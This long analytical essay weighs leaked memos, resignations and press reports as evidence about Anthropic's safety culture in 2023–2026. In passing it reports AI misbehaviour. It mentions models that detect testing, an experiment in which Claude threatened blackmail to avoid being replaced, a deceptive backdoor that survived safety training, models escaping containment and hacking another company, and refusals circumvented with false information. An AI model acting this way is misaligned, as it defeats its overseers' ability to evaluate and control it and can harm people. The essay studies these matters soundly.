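Much of the memo is about safeguards. OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms and added a technical "safety layer", which Amodei judged "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He reasoned that a model lacks information about whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, and that users can get round its refusals, often just by giving it false information about the data. He wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired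 data", the use that worried Anthropic most.

Amodei was a party to those talks, so his account of the offer needs support from someone else. A few days later, OpenAI changed its contract to forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. This gives his account a little support because it suggests that the gap he described was real, but it doesn't confirm what the Pentagon offered him.

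One passage deals with staff who raise concerns. Palantir, the data company through which Anthropic had served US agencies, had offered a system that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei wrote that Palantir had assumed Anthropic's problem was "you have some unhappy employees", who could be placated or kept from seeing what was happening. His plain contempt for the idea is good evidence that he did not want his staff to think of safeguards as a way to calm them, though he was writing to the same staff, so the passage also flattered them.

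The rest of the memo was angrier. Amodei accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "straight up lies" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He worried that Altman's version would persuade OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch" because of "selection effects". He meant that people who choose to work at a company, and stay, tend to believe its leaders, which also applies to the Anthropic employees who received the memo.

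The memo offended some of Anthropic's sympathisers. Critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

Amodei confirmed the memo in his statement of 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said that Anthropic had not leaked it or told anyone else to, and that he had written it on a difficult day. "I apologize for the tone of the post," he wrote, adding that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was six days out of date. He did not withdraw any particular claim, and his wording left open the possibility that he still believed all of them.

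Amodei told Patel in February that he could be unfiltered with people he trusts, and weeks later he told the public that an unfiltered message did not contain his considered views. Both can be true, since people write things in anger that they later drop. But a researcher at Anthropic who wants to base an argument on one of his Slack messages now has to guess whether it reflects his considered views.

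The leak's effect on the company is less clear than press accounts suggested. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor opinion piece *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, says that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute and that the memo encouraged officials to carry out their threat. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also says the memo jeopardized the negotiations. But Hegseth had announced the designation five days before the memo became public, and Anthropic received the formal letter on the day The Information published the memo. The leak did not start the dispute, though it could have hastened the letter by a few hours or ended a chance of avoiding it.

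Investors were meanwhile pressing for a settlement. According to The Decoder's account of Reuters reporting, some complained about how Amodei negotiated, but an anonymous source said he could not now give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers". If that is right, staff opinion limited what the chief executive could do, which is a stronger form of influence than a reply in a Slack channel. But staff opinion supported a position he had already taken in public, so this case tells us little about what happens when staff want him to reverse himself.

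### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government had issued an export control order that barred any foreign national from accessing them, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to a company statement quoted by Stocktwits. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning the models off.

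The New York Times then reported on how staff saw the order. According to Gizmodo, some were convinced that the administration was trying to harm the company's business. Gizmodo linked the order to the months of conflict that had begun with the Pentagon.

The administration gave a different account. The day before the order, Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent because he was worried that outsiders could jailbreak the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Officials told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had uncovered only minor, known weaknesses that people could also find in other public models.

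The employees were well placed to describe their own mood, but not the motives of officials in Washington. They also had reasons to think the worst, since the order locked some of them out of models their own company had built, and the others had just watched the government take a product off the market. Their suspicion suited Anthropic's interests, so they risked nothing by voicing it to colleagues, and the company had no reason to disown it.

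A study of safety culture would benefit more from knowing whether anyone inside thought the jailbreak was serious and said so before the launch, which a view of the government's motives doesn't show. If anything, that view points to a difficulty such an employee would face. When a company feels under attack, an employee who says the attacker has a point can look disloyal, even if she is only repeating what she said a month earlier.

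### The group chat after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. On 13 September, the New York Times quoted messages between some of his former colleagues. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public", and called that a good thing. Isaac and Conger report that they saw the chat themselves in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, a shorter version of their article.

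The Irish Times version includes no comment from Anthropic on the messages. Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post and a day before the article. He may have been responding to the mood among his staff, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell.

These few lines are better evidence about Anthropic than their length suggests, because the writers were not addressing the public or their managers. They treated Coxon's warning as old news. Coxon was not a lone dissenter, since at least two colleagues thought he had said what their group already believed, and Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger said much the same under their own names.

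The word "all" is doubtful because it covers only the people in the chat, who probably joined it because they shared the worry. If the chat had 40 members and every one agreed with Coxon, they would make up less than 1% of about 5,300 staff. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which roughly 12% of staff had signed by the end of its first day, gives a far better idea of how many people were worried, although it reveals less about how strongly they felt.

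### Talk outside the official channels

In the same Times article, a dozen employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google said that AI workers held such conversations in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Many of the workers hoped to organise and raise awareness of the risks. Nine people said that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been meeting to discuss what to do since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

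The article's account of encrypted chats doesn't show that staff distrust Anthropic's notebook channels. It pools people from several companies, places part of the talk in office channels, and doesn't say which service hosted the chat it quotes. Much of the talk outside office channels can be explained by the fact that people at rival companies have no shared workplace channel, since an OpenAI researcher can't log in to Anthropic's Slack. Friends in the same profession also have dinner together anyway.

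Still, some of it probably reflects caution. An employee who writes in an encrypted chat keeps her words away from her manager and out of the summaries Claude makes of Anthropic's Slack messages. She can try out an alarming idea on people who won't hold it against her, which may improve her argument. But the idea reaches nobody who can act on it unless someone takes it further. Rodney Rocha's unsent email at NASA, for example, went no further than a colleague.

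Six of the employees told the Times that workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Private discussions therefore seem to have contributed to open arguments with leaders at some of these companies, though the article doesn't say which. Two people said colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private safety chats they belonged to. The same people may belong to many of these chats, so the number of chats may be a poor guide to how many employees are involved.

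Someone who suspects a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy may tell friends over dinner and feel that she has done her duty, even though this is not a formal report.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tried to turn such private talk into something more organised. It began as a small effort outside any formal structure, and aimed to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned. She wrote that people at AI companies might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

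Mishkin was describing Hirschman's choice between exit and voice, with the emphasis on voice. Her word "leverage" fits, because a company that needs scarce researchers has to care whether they leave, and thirty threatening to go together would worry it more than one would. The coalition might be most useful in a case like the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, when no employee could report a breach, though a group could still insist on the old promise. But the Times gives no membership figure and does not say whether anyone from Anthropic joined, so for now the coalition shows what some AI workers wanted more than what they could do.

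In June 2024, 13 people, including current and former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking AI companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously. They argued that the public depended on company insiders because governments barely regulated AI, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. Anthropic's anonymous hotline met part of the request, but it didn't help people who wanted to debate the risks in public.

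### What a leak can and can't show

Leaks are strong evidence of tone because the writers did not prepare their words for outsiders. A public statement from Anthropic about OpenAI's Pentagon deal would not have included the phrase "gullible bunch", and people who read only the apology would not know how angry Amodei was. But he wrote the memo within hours of three hostile announcements. It is good evidence of how he talks to staff on a bad day, but a person's first reaction may be a worse guide to his settled opinion than what he writes a week later.

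Leaked memos and chat messages are weak evidence of how many people share a view, because somebody chose which ones to pass on and may have cut them. Suppose a channel holds 500 messages about a launch, of which 490 are routine and ten are furious. A leaker who wants to alarm the public will send the ten, and one who wants to defend the company will send some of the 490. Every message would be genuine, but the two reporters who received them would give very different accounts of the company. Reporters select again when they quote two lines from a long chat.

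The fact that a memo leaked says almost nothing about how many readers disliked it, because one person is enough. If each employee had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a given memo, independently of the others, the chance that it got out would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

where n is the number of people who receive it. With the 940 employees of early 2025 the result is about 9%. With 2,000 it is 18%, and with 5,300 it is 41%. The one in 10,000 is invented, and real employees are not equally likely to leak or to be angry about the same memo. But the direction is right. A chief executive who writes just as frankly to a staff five times as large should expect more leaks even if the new people are exactly as loyal as the old ones.

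Albergotti thinks Amodei should have known this. He describes a founder who talked openly on Slack when the company was a small research group, trusting employees to keep what he said private, and who kept doing so after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars. In his view the memo "would no doubt leak". That is partly hindsight, given Heath's count of two leaks in all, but it fairly describes the risk from then on.

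None of the four leaks contains an employee's objection to a particular test or launch at Anthropic. Two were messages from the chief executive about money, rivals and the government. The employees' remarks were about the government's motives and the danger of AI in general. Some employees probably did write such objections, and they or their readers probably thought that leaking the details of an unreleased model would be wrong or too risky for their careers. It is also possible that nobody did. Either way, we can't learn from the leaks whether a specific safety concern changes a decision.

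### Whether Anthropic tightened its rules

There is no public evidence that the leaks or the share listing led Anthropic to narrow who can read internal messages or tell staff to write less, as many companies would after leaks like these. Anthropic dismissed one person after the Gulf leak, presumably under existing rules.

Anthropic responded to several other exposures with technical measures. In March 2026 it accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the code behind Claude Code, days after Fortune reported that thousands of its internal files, including a draft announcement of the Mythos model, had been on a publicly accessible system. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the release process, in which staff had missed a manual step, and said the company was automating more of it, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). The reported remedy did not include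 limiting what employees could see.

In October, outside researchers from the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, pay details and some Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic closed off that access the same day and disabled the third-party business software that had let them in, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). As far as anyone has reported, these steps did not change what staff could read. But the episode gave employees another reason to think before writing candidly on Slack, because outsiders can now obtain messages without a colleague leaking them.

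The reported restrictions connected with the listing concerned shares. Anthropic considered requiring employees to sell stock on preset schedules, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*, which relays a report by The Information. A share offering also involves a "quiet period", when management has to be careful about what it says in public, especially about future earnings. *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, on the personal finance blog Financial Samurai, describes these limits in general terms and mentions no special rule for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had already filed confidentially with the regulator when Hubinger wrote his post about the chance of human extinction.

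The openness also seems to have continued after the leaks. In April, a month after the apology, Avasare described the notebook channels in the present tense, and in November the Washington Post reported that Amodei gave talks twice a month.

This absence of evidence deserves only moderate weight. A company that cut back access to its Slack channels would have no reason to announce it, and employees who told a reporter would be breaking confidentiality. Communication may also become more guarded without new restrictions. Amodei could keep every channel open but write blander notes, and colleagues might do the same after seeing what happened to his. Outsiders would have trouble detecting that, because people have little reason to leak a dull memo.

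## Resignations: Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and others

Two Anthropic researchers publicly announced their resignations in 2026. Mrinank Sharma posted a farewell letter in February, and Jacob Coxon said in September that he was quitting because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The press treated both statements as warnings about Anthropic, but the two men made quite different claims, and neither is known to have identified a warning that the company ignored.

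### Sharma's letter

Sharma's last day was 9 February 2026. He posted his resignation letter on Twitter before he went to work that morning, and later published it in his newsletter as *Why I Left Anthropic*. He had joined Anthropic in 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the team formed in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

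In the letter, Sharma wrote that he had studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. He had also developed defences against people using AI to help make biological weapons, and got them into production. He wrote one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He was "especially proud" of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", which he said were meant to help the company live its values.

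Much of the letter is warm. He praises his colleagues' kindness and their "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He then writes that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in the company, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in wider society.

It is fair to read Sharma's remark about pressure as a comment on Anthropic, since it appears in the part about the organisation. But he names himself first and society last, and he says only that people at the company face pressure, which leaves open how often they give in to it.

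He names no launch, test, policy or person in the letter. Later the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell short. The letter doesn't mention that change, though he may well have known it was coming, since he led a safety team.

In a footnote to the sentence about pressure, Sharma says he wrote about it at greater length in two internal documents, one on planning for uncertain and dangerous situations and the other titled *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He writes that he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevent him, so outsiders can't tell whether they describe a particular failure or make a general argument. The second title suggests he thought accountability inside Anthropic could be stronger. If so, the head of a safety team could put such a view in writing and keep his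 job. Sharma says he is proud of his "efforts" but doesn't say what came of them.

Several reports made the letter sound more like an accusation than it was. Landymore wrote that Sharma claimed employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but left out that Sharma had said the same of himself and of society. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* placed him in "a wave of departures over safety risks and ethical dilemmas". It also listed the industry's sycophancy among the crises he feared, but the letter mentions sycophancy only as something he had researched. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quoted the whole passage, but took it to imply that Anthropic might be deviating from its principles to compete, though Sharma doesn't mention competitors.

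He said he had not expected so many people to read the letter and had only wanted to say goodbye honestly. He planned to move back to Britain, write, perhaps study poetry, and stay quiet for a while. The letter is an odd source for a study of safety culture because he wrote it for people who already knew what he was talking about.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Coxon wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly." He said both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

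Coxon explained differently for each company why people who believe this go on building the technology. At OpenAI, he wrote, many staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in CTech). At Anthropic, by his account, they understand the stakes well but are locked in a race to build the technology first. According to Fortune (2026), they race because they trust no rival to be as careful.

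Coxon, one of fairly few people who have worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's staff saw the danger more clearly, but that this made little difference to what they did. If he is right, more warnings from staff wouldn't change much, because everyone already agrees with them and has a reason to carry on regardless.

Coxon also told CTech's readers that executives and senior researchers may sound more measured in public than in private, a claim outsiders can partly check. Dario Amodei is a poor example, because the risk estimate he gave publicly in 2025 was about the same as the one in his private 2022 memo. Coxon may have had other people in mind.

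The day after his posts, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what would happen later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought people sometimes felt an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

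This is consistent with "neither company is acting responsibly", because a company could run every test its own rules require and still, in Coxon's opinion, act irresponsibly by building the next model at all. Stanciuc makes a similar point. Coxon said the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but he didn't call it fake. The headline on the Axios interview calls him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but he said he had none to report.

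His admission is quite credible because it weakened his own case, but its scope is narrow. Coxon worked on pretraining, and other teams make most of the decisions about whether a finished model is safe to sell, months later. He had also joined only that spring. If an Anthropic employee had skipped a test in July, he would not have found out, even if nobody had hidden it.

Coxon was more specific about the models, saying that AI systems recognising when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anthropic's system cards had already reported this behaviour. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass, and an employee who relies on the results may not realise that anything is wrong.

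His proposals went further than those in "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that hundreds of Anthropic staff had signed in July. He called for AI companies to coordinate and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving the models might be necessary, according to Mint. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he was with protesters outside its headquarters. He told Agence France-Presse (AFP) there that Anthropic should refuse to let its models build their successors on their own, and accused it of planning to let them do so as early as 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

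Axios, the AP and AFP don't report that he took a concern to a manager, a founder or the hotline and got a bad answer, though he may have done so and not mentioned it. He had at least talked to colleagues, since one later wrote that he "took the group chat public". His resignation is good evidence of what researchers believed, but it doesn't add a case of Anthropic hearing a safety concern and ignoring it.

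### Four months, and the wrong shares

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, but many readers thought he had spent three years there. In his own post, he said he had spent "the last three years" on pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) is about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", though the AP article beneath it correctly gives the three years as his time at both companies.

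He therefore joined Anthropic around May 2026, after a little over two and a half years at OpenAI. AFP reports three years at OpenAI and "a few months" at Anthropic, a small difference that probably comes from rounding. He joined after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training and after the dispute with the Pentagon, so he knew of those events only from colleagues or the news. But he was there in the summer when the company disclosed that its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, and he cited the cyber incidents across the industry as a sign of the danger.

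Coxon's equity has also caused confusion. He told Axios that employees must stay six months before their stock vests and that he left "before any of my equity vested". He was two months short and would have reached six months in early November, shortly before the listing. In November, reports appeared that he had pledged to donate his equity. Zvi Mowshowitz announced the pledge in his newsletter's table of contents without naming the company there, so a reader could easily conclude that Coxon had kept Anthropic shares.

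Coxon told Axios in September that he still held his equity, which was from OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had not given it up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People mocked him on social media, and a few days later he committed to giving the full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

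AFP says Coxon left Anthropic before his shares "fully vested", which could mean that some of them had. None would have, because vesting required at least six months of service and he had worked there for four. His own statement to Axios is also more direct, so AFP's wording is probably imprecise.

He has not yet fulfilled the pledge, which he made under pressure from strangers, and he has not disclosed how many OpenAI shares he holds. But his message ran against his financial interest in any case, because OpenAI hoped to list in 2027 and a political campaign to slow AI companies down was unlikely to help its share price.

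### Friendlier and quieter departures

Fortune noted that Anthropic had largely avoided dramatic resignations of this kind before Coxon, and that departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. The people who left OpenAI also tended to be more specific. In the same week as Sharma's letter, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay that objected to its public decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham sent colleagues a message before he quit, accusing OpenAI of turning his research team into a propaganda arm, according to Landymore.

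I know of no public resignation from Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 that makes a charge like Hitzig's, naming a decision the writer opposed. This is some evidence in the company's favour, but it isn't overwhelming. OpenAI is older and has a far bigger consumer business, and employees who chose Anthropic for its mission may be more reluctant to embarrass it. Someone who still believes Anthropic is the least bad AI company has a reason to leave politely even if she is angry.

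Some departures were friendly. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and left in February 2025. He wrote that he had enjoyed the research environment and the people but that another opportunity was too compelling, and he thanked his managers. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who then oversaw much of its science, said the company was sad to see him go and supported his decision. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about safety culture from this exchange, since a researcher who had a complaint but wanted to protect his career might have written the same message.

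PC Gamer lists three more people who left in early 2026: the engineer Harsh Mehta, the scientist Behnam Neyshabur and the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro. All three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Scandinaro went to OpenAI, the rival that Anthropic's founders left over safety, to run its preparedness team, which assesses whether models are dangerous. Scandinaro evidently doesn't believe that Anthropic is the only place to do safety work. The move could be a criticism of Anthropic, but a bigger job explains it just as well.

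Ivan Vendrov left in 2023 and wrote his recollections of the company three years later. They are more informative than any of the farewell messages, partly because he wasn't saying goodbye to colleagues and could describe both the openness he admired and the arguments he kept losing. Later accounts of the 2026 departures may also be more informative, and Sharma promised his readers that they would hear from him again.

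### What leavers are free to say

Employees who leave Anthropic may criticise the company but can't publish its secrets. In July 2024, after OpenAI got into trouble over agreements that threatened the vested equity of ex-employees who criticised it, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity. He admitted that it had routinely put non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise an employer, into severance agreements and some contracts outside the US. He said the company was removing them, would let people say they had signed one, and would not enforce them against anybody who raised a safety concern. Anthropic made a similar promise in the version of the RSP it published that October. Confidentiality obligations still apply, as Sharma's two documents show. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees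 from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it doesn't give anyone a right to post test results on X.

These confidentiality rules probably shape the public record a good deal. Former employees can safely say that the race is dangerous or that values are hard to live by, but they risk a breach if they describe a particular test, just as current employees do. A vague resignation letter is therefore weaker evidence that the writer had nothing specific to report than it would be if the writer could publish everything. Coxon's case is a little different because he was evidently willing to say a lot and volunteered that he had seen no compromise on safety. Confidentiality might have stopped him from describing a compromise, but it didn't require him to deny having seen one.

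### Sharma and Coxon against the six tests

The table applies the six tests for insider testimony to both men.

| Test | Sharma | Coxon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-hand access | At least two years at the company, the last of them leading a safety team | About four months in pretraining, after more than two years at OpenAI |
| Personal stake | Probably kept vested Anthropic shares | No vested Anthropic shares; OpenAI shares, whose value he later promised to give away |
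| Specificity | No decision named; the detail is in two confidential documents | No breach alleged; some checkable claims about the models and the race |
| Corroboration | Other staff describe similar pressure over time | Hubinger, Marks and former colleagues agreed about the danger |
| Cost of speaking | A senior job and any unvested shares | A job and all his Anthropic shares, two months before they began to vest |
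| Selection effects | One of few leavers who published anything | The same, and chosen by a huge audience |

Sharma had much better access. He worked where launches and safety measures meet, and he had been there long enough to compare Anthropic at 2,500 people with Anthropic when it was much smaller. He would be the better of the two to question under oath about whether the company acts on concerns. But his public statement is the less useful one, because no reporter could check it.

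Sharma's stake is harder to judge than Coxon's. PC Gamer joked that his shares had perhaps just vested, but if the six-month rule also applied when he was hired, some had vested long before he left. He may not have been able to sell them. Anthropic bought back shares from current and former staff in 2025, up to $2 million each, but only from people who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Sharma joined in 2023 and may have fallen just short. A former employee with a large holding he can't yet sell has a reason to be gentle, which would explain the tone of the letter, but a simpler explanation is that he liked his colleagues.

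Coxon's account is the most credible when judged by what leaving cost him. He gave up Anthropic shares weeks before one of the largest listings in history, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. At least in his case, this answers the suspicion that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. Axios pointed out that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon did gain fame, which will help him as he looks for work at a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety, but it seems unlikely that he planned this. He told AFP he was "very surprised by everything".

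Coxon's claims are only partly corroborated. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and Marks said much the same, which is strong support for a claim about other people's beliefs. Neither confirmed Coxon's claim that Anthropic acts irresponsibly, and Hubinger said it was trying its best. Sharma's claim about pressure lacks detail, but it has some support, since Daniela Amodei and Ethan Perez have both described safety work as pressed for time.

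The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023. He thinks the difference this time was the reach and the political climate. If Coxon's post had drawn little attention, the evidence inside Anthropic would have been the same, but this section would probably be about Sharma.

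### What a resignation can measure

A resignation shows a belief held at a cost, but it barely touches the question of how often a company ignores its staff.

It is hard to tell from the number of public resignations how often a company's leaders wrongly brush aside safety concerns. Imagine two AI companies, each with 200 employees who raise a serious safety concern in a year. Leaders wrongly brush aside 50 of these employees at the first company and 150 at the second. If one in 50 of those brushed aside resigns with a public letter, the first company should expect one public resignation a year on average and the second should expect three. If the resignations are independent, the chance of exactly two is about 18% at the first company and 22% at the second, so an outsider who counted two letters would have almost no idea which company she was looking at.

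Other counts would help her more. A year with no letters has a chance of about 37% at the first company and 5% at the second, so it would be evidence that she was looking at the better one. Five letters would be roughly thirty times as likely at the worse one. But these figures depend on the one in 50, which nobody knows for any real company. If employees at the second company were a third as likely to go public, perhaps because they had more shares to lose or more faith in the mission, both companies would produce the same number of letters on average.

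Anthropic had two widely reported resignations of this kind in 2026. Neither man said that leaders had brushed him aside, so it would be a mistake to count their resignations as cases of ignored concerns. Most people who leave give no public account. If one in twelve employees left during 2026, when the average headcount was around 3,500, that would be nearly 300 people, of whom only two have spoken publicly at any length.

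Coxon later told Reich that he was not sure leaving had been right, that he might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", and that going back was "not completely out of the question". Marks said he stayed in the hope of having that impact. They differ only slightly over where one researcher can do more good, and a resignation mainly reflects a person's judgment on that question.

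At Stanford, Coxon also accused the leading companies of giving only "lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees happy and prevent a "mass exodus". He was talking about the industry, and after four months in pretraining he was not in a position to know the leaders' motives, though he could better judge how restless the researchers were. If leaders do fear an exodus, the people who stay have more influence than their numbers suggest, roughly as Albert Hirschman argued about the threat of exit. An anonymous source gave a little support for this at Anthropic, telling Reuters in March that Amodei could not give in to the Pentagon without alienating a core group of employees.

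## Press reports from inside the company as it grew, 2023 to 2026

Most people who leave Anthropic publish nothing, and most who stay don't post about their employer. Some will talk to a reporter, often anonymously. Reporters have been visiting the company or interviewing its staff since it had about 150 employees, so their articles are the closest thing outsiders have to repeated observations. The articles are hard to compare because each reporter met different people on different terms.

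### Summer 2023, about 150 employees

Anthropic let Kevin Roose of The New York Times visit while it prepared to launch Claude 2, and he published a feature in July 2023. He spent weeks interviewing executives, engineers and researchers, and sat in on product team meetings. One employee told him over lunch that he thought there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade.

In November 2026, Roose went back to his notebook for a podcast, which is excerpted in NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026). His notes describe "the most worried company I have covered". Everyone he talked to, whatever their job, was preoccupied with AI safety. The business team was one man and perhaps a colleague, who worked at the researchers' discretion. The man told Roose they had to make money so that the researchers could "save the world". Roose expected Anthropic to be guided more by "what they can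 stomach" than by profit, and wrote that he did not know why anyone would invest.

Notes taken at the time are better evidence than memories, though Roose chose these lines for a light-hearted show. His co-host's fiancé works at Anthropic, and the company gives money to NPR. Those ties probably matter little, because the lines are consistent with the feature he published in 2023.

Roose also admitted to missing two things. Staff had told him that all the co-founders held equal shares, but he forgot and reported it as news when the share prospectus confirmed it three years later. He also missed that the company was close to collapse. Its biggest investor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was facing criminal charges. People inside felt the danger but projected confidence, and Roose didn't notice. Invited reporters hear about the worries that staff are comfortable sharing,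 so employees readily told him that AI might kill everybody but not that their employer might go under.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, also from July 2023, opens in a meeting of the alignment team. Evan Hubinger, then a research scientist there, wanted to train a version of Claude to deceive people. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply the standard method for making chatbots behave, which rewards answers people prefer, and see whether the deception survived.

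Jared Kaplan, the co-founder leading the meeting, warned Hubinger that simple deception might disappear in training because it was inefficient. Hubinger partly agreed, but said that if it disappeared, they might just not have tried hard enough to create it.

In this exchange, a researcher held his ground against a founder. That is better evidence of openness than a leader's description of it, though both men knew a journalist was in the room. It was also the easiest kind of disagreement to have with a boss, because an experiment could settle it, which isn't true of whether Anthropic should slow down. Hubinger and his colleagues published related work in January 2024, and the behaviour they planted in their models often survived standard safety training.

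Ivan Vendrov had resigned in April 2023, shortly before both articles appeared. NDTV reports that he began to doubt the company's work within weeks of joining. He thought it was prioritizing commercial uses, such as automating customer support, to pay for bigger models. Roose saw the business side as an afterthought. Both impressions may be accurate, because Roose was comparing Anthropic with other technology companies and Vendrov was comparing it with what he had hoped for. The complaint that commerce was crowding out the mission is therefore about as old as the company's first product, so growth alone can't have caused it.

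Vendrov also recalls telling a co-founder, before he took the job, that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder disagreed, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that he spoke to them regularly. "They trust me," he added. Vendrov says this was when he decided to join, though a junior employee has no way to check such an argument.

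### 2025 and early 2026, from 1,000 to 2,500 employees

The accounts from the middle years rely more on named people. Steven Levy's Wired profile of March 2025 told the story largely through Dario and Daniela Amodei. Matteo Wong's *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, in The Atlantic in January 2026, portrayed a company that keeps warning about AI while speeding up its development. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher there, told Wong that things were moving "uncomfortably fast". His remark is milder than what Hubinger wrote eight months later, but Ethan Perez and Daniela Amodei made the same complaint about time.

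In a New Yorker article about Anthropic that winter, Gideon Lewis-Kraus quoted an unnamed member of the alignment-science team on an experiment in which Claude, placed in an invented company, learned that an engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. The team member, whom Willison quotes, said the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people".

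A member of that team would know why it ran the experiment, so the statement deserves more trust than it would from a "person familiar with the company." The admission is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, since critics had accused it of staging scares. Even so, one member of a team can't establish what everyone else on it intended.

### Autumn 2026, more than 5,000 employees

In September the Financial Times wrote about a rift over the safety push, and the New York Times quoted the group chat of Coxon's former colleagues. In October Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has covered AI safety for years, published an account from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz discussed it in a newsletter, calling the company's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)".

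Jasmine Sun wrote about the staff's beliefs for The New York Times around the time of the listing. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees had become millionaires, but she found little euphoria, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. They were more concerned with mass unemployment and with recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can build better versions of themselves without people. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* reports that one employee told her Dario Amodei believed Anthropic "might become more powerful than the government".

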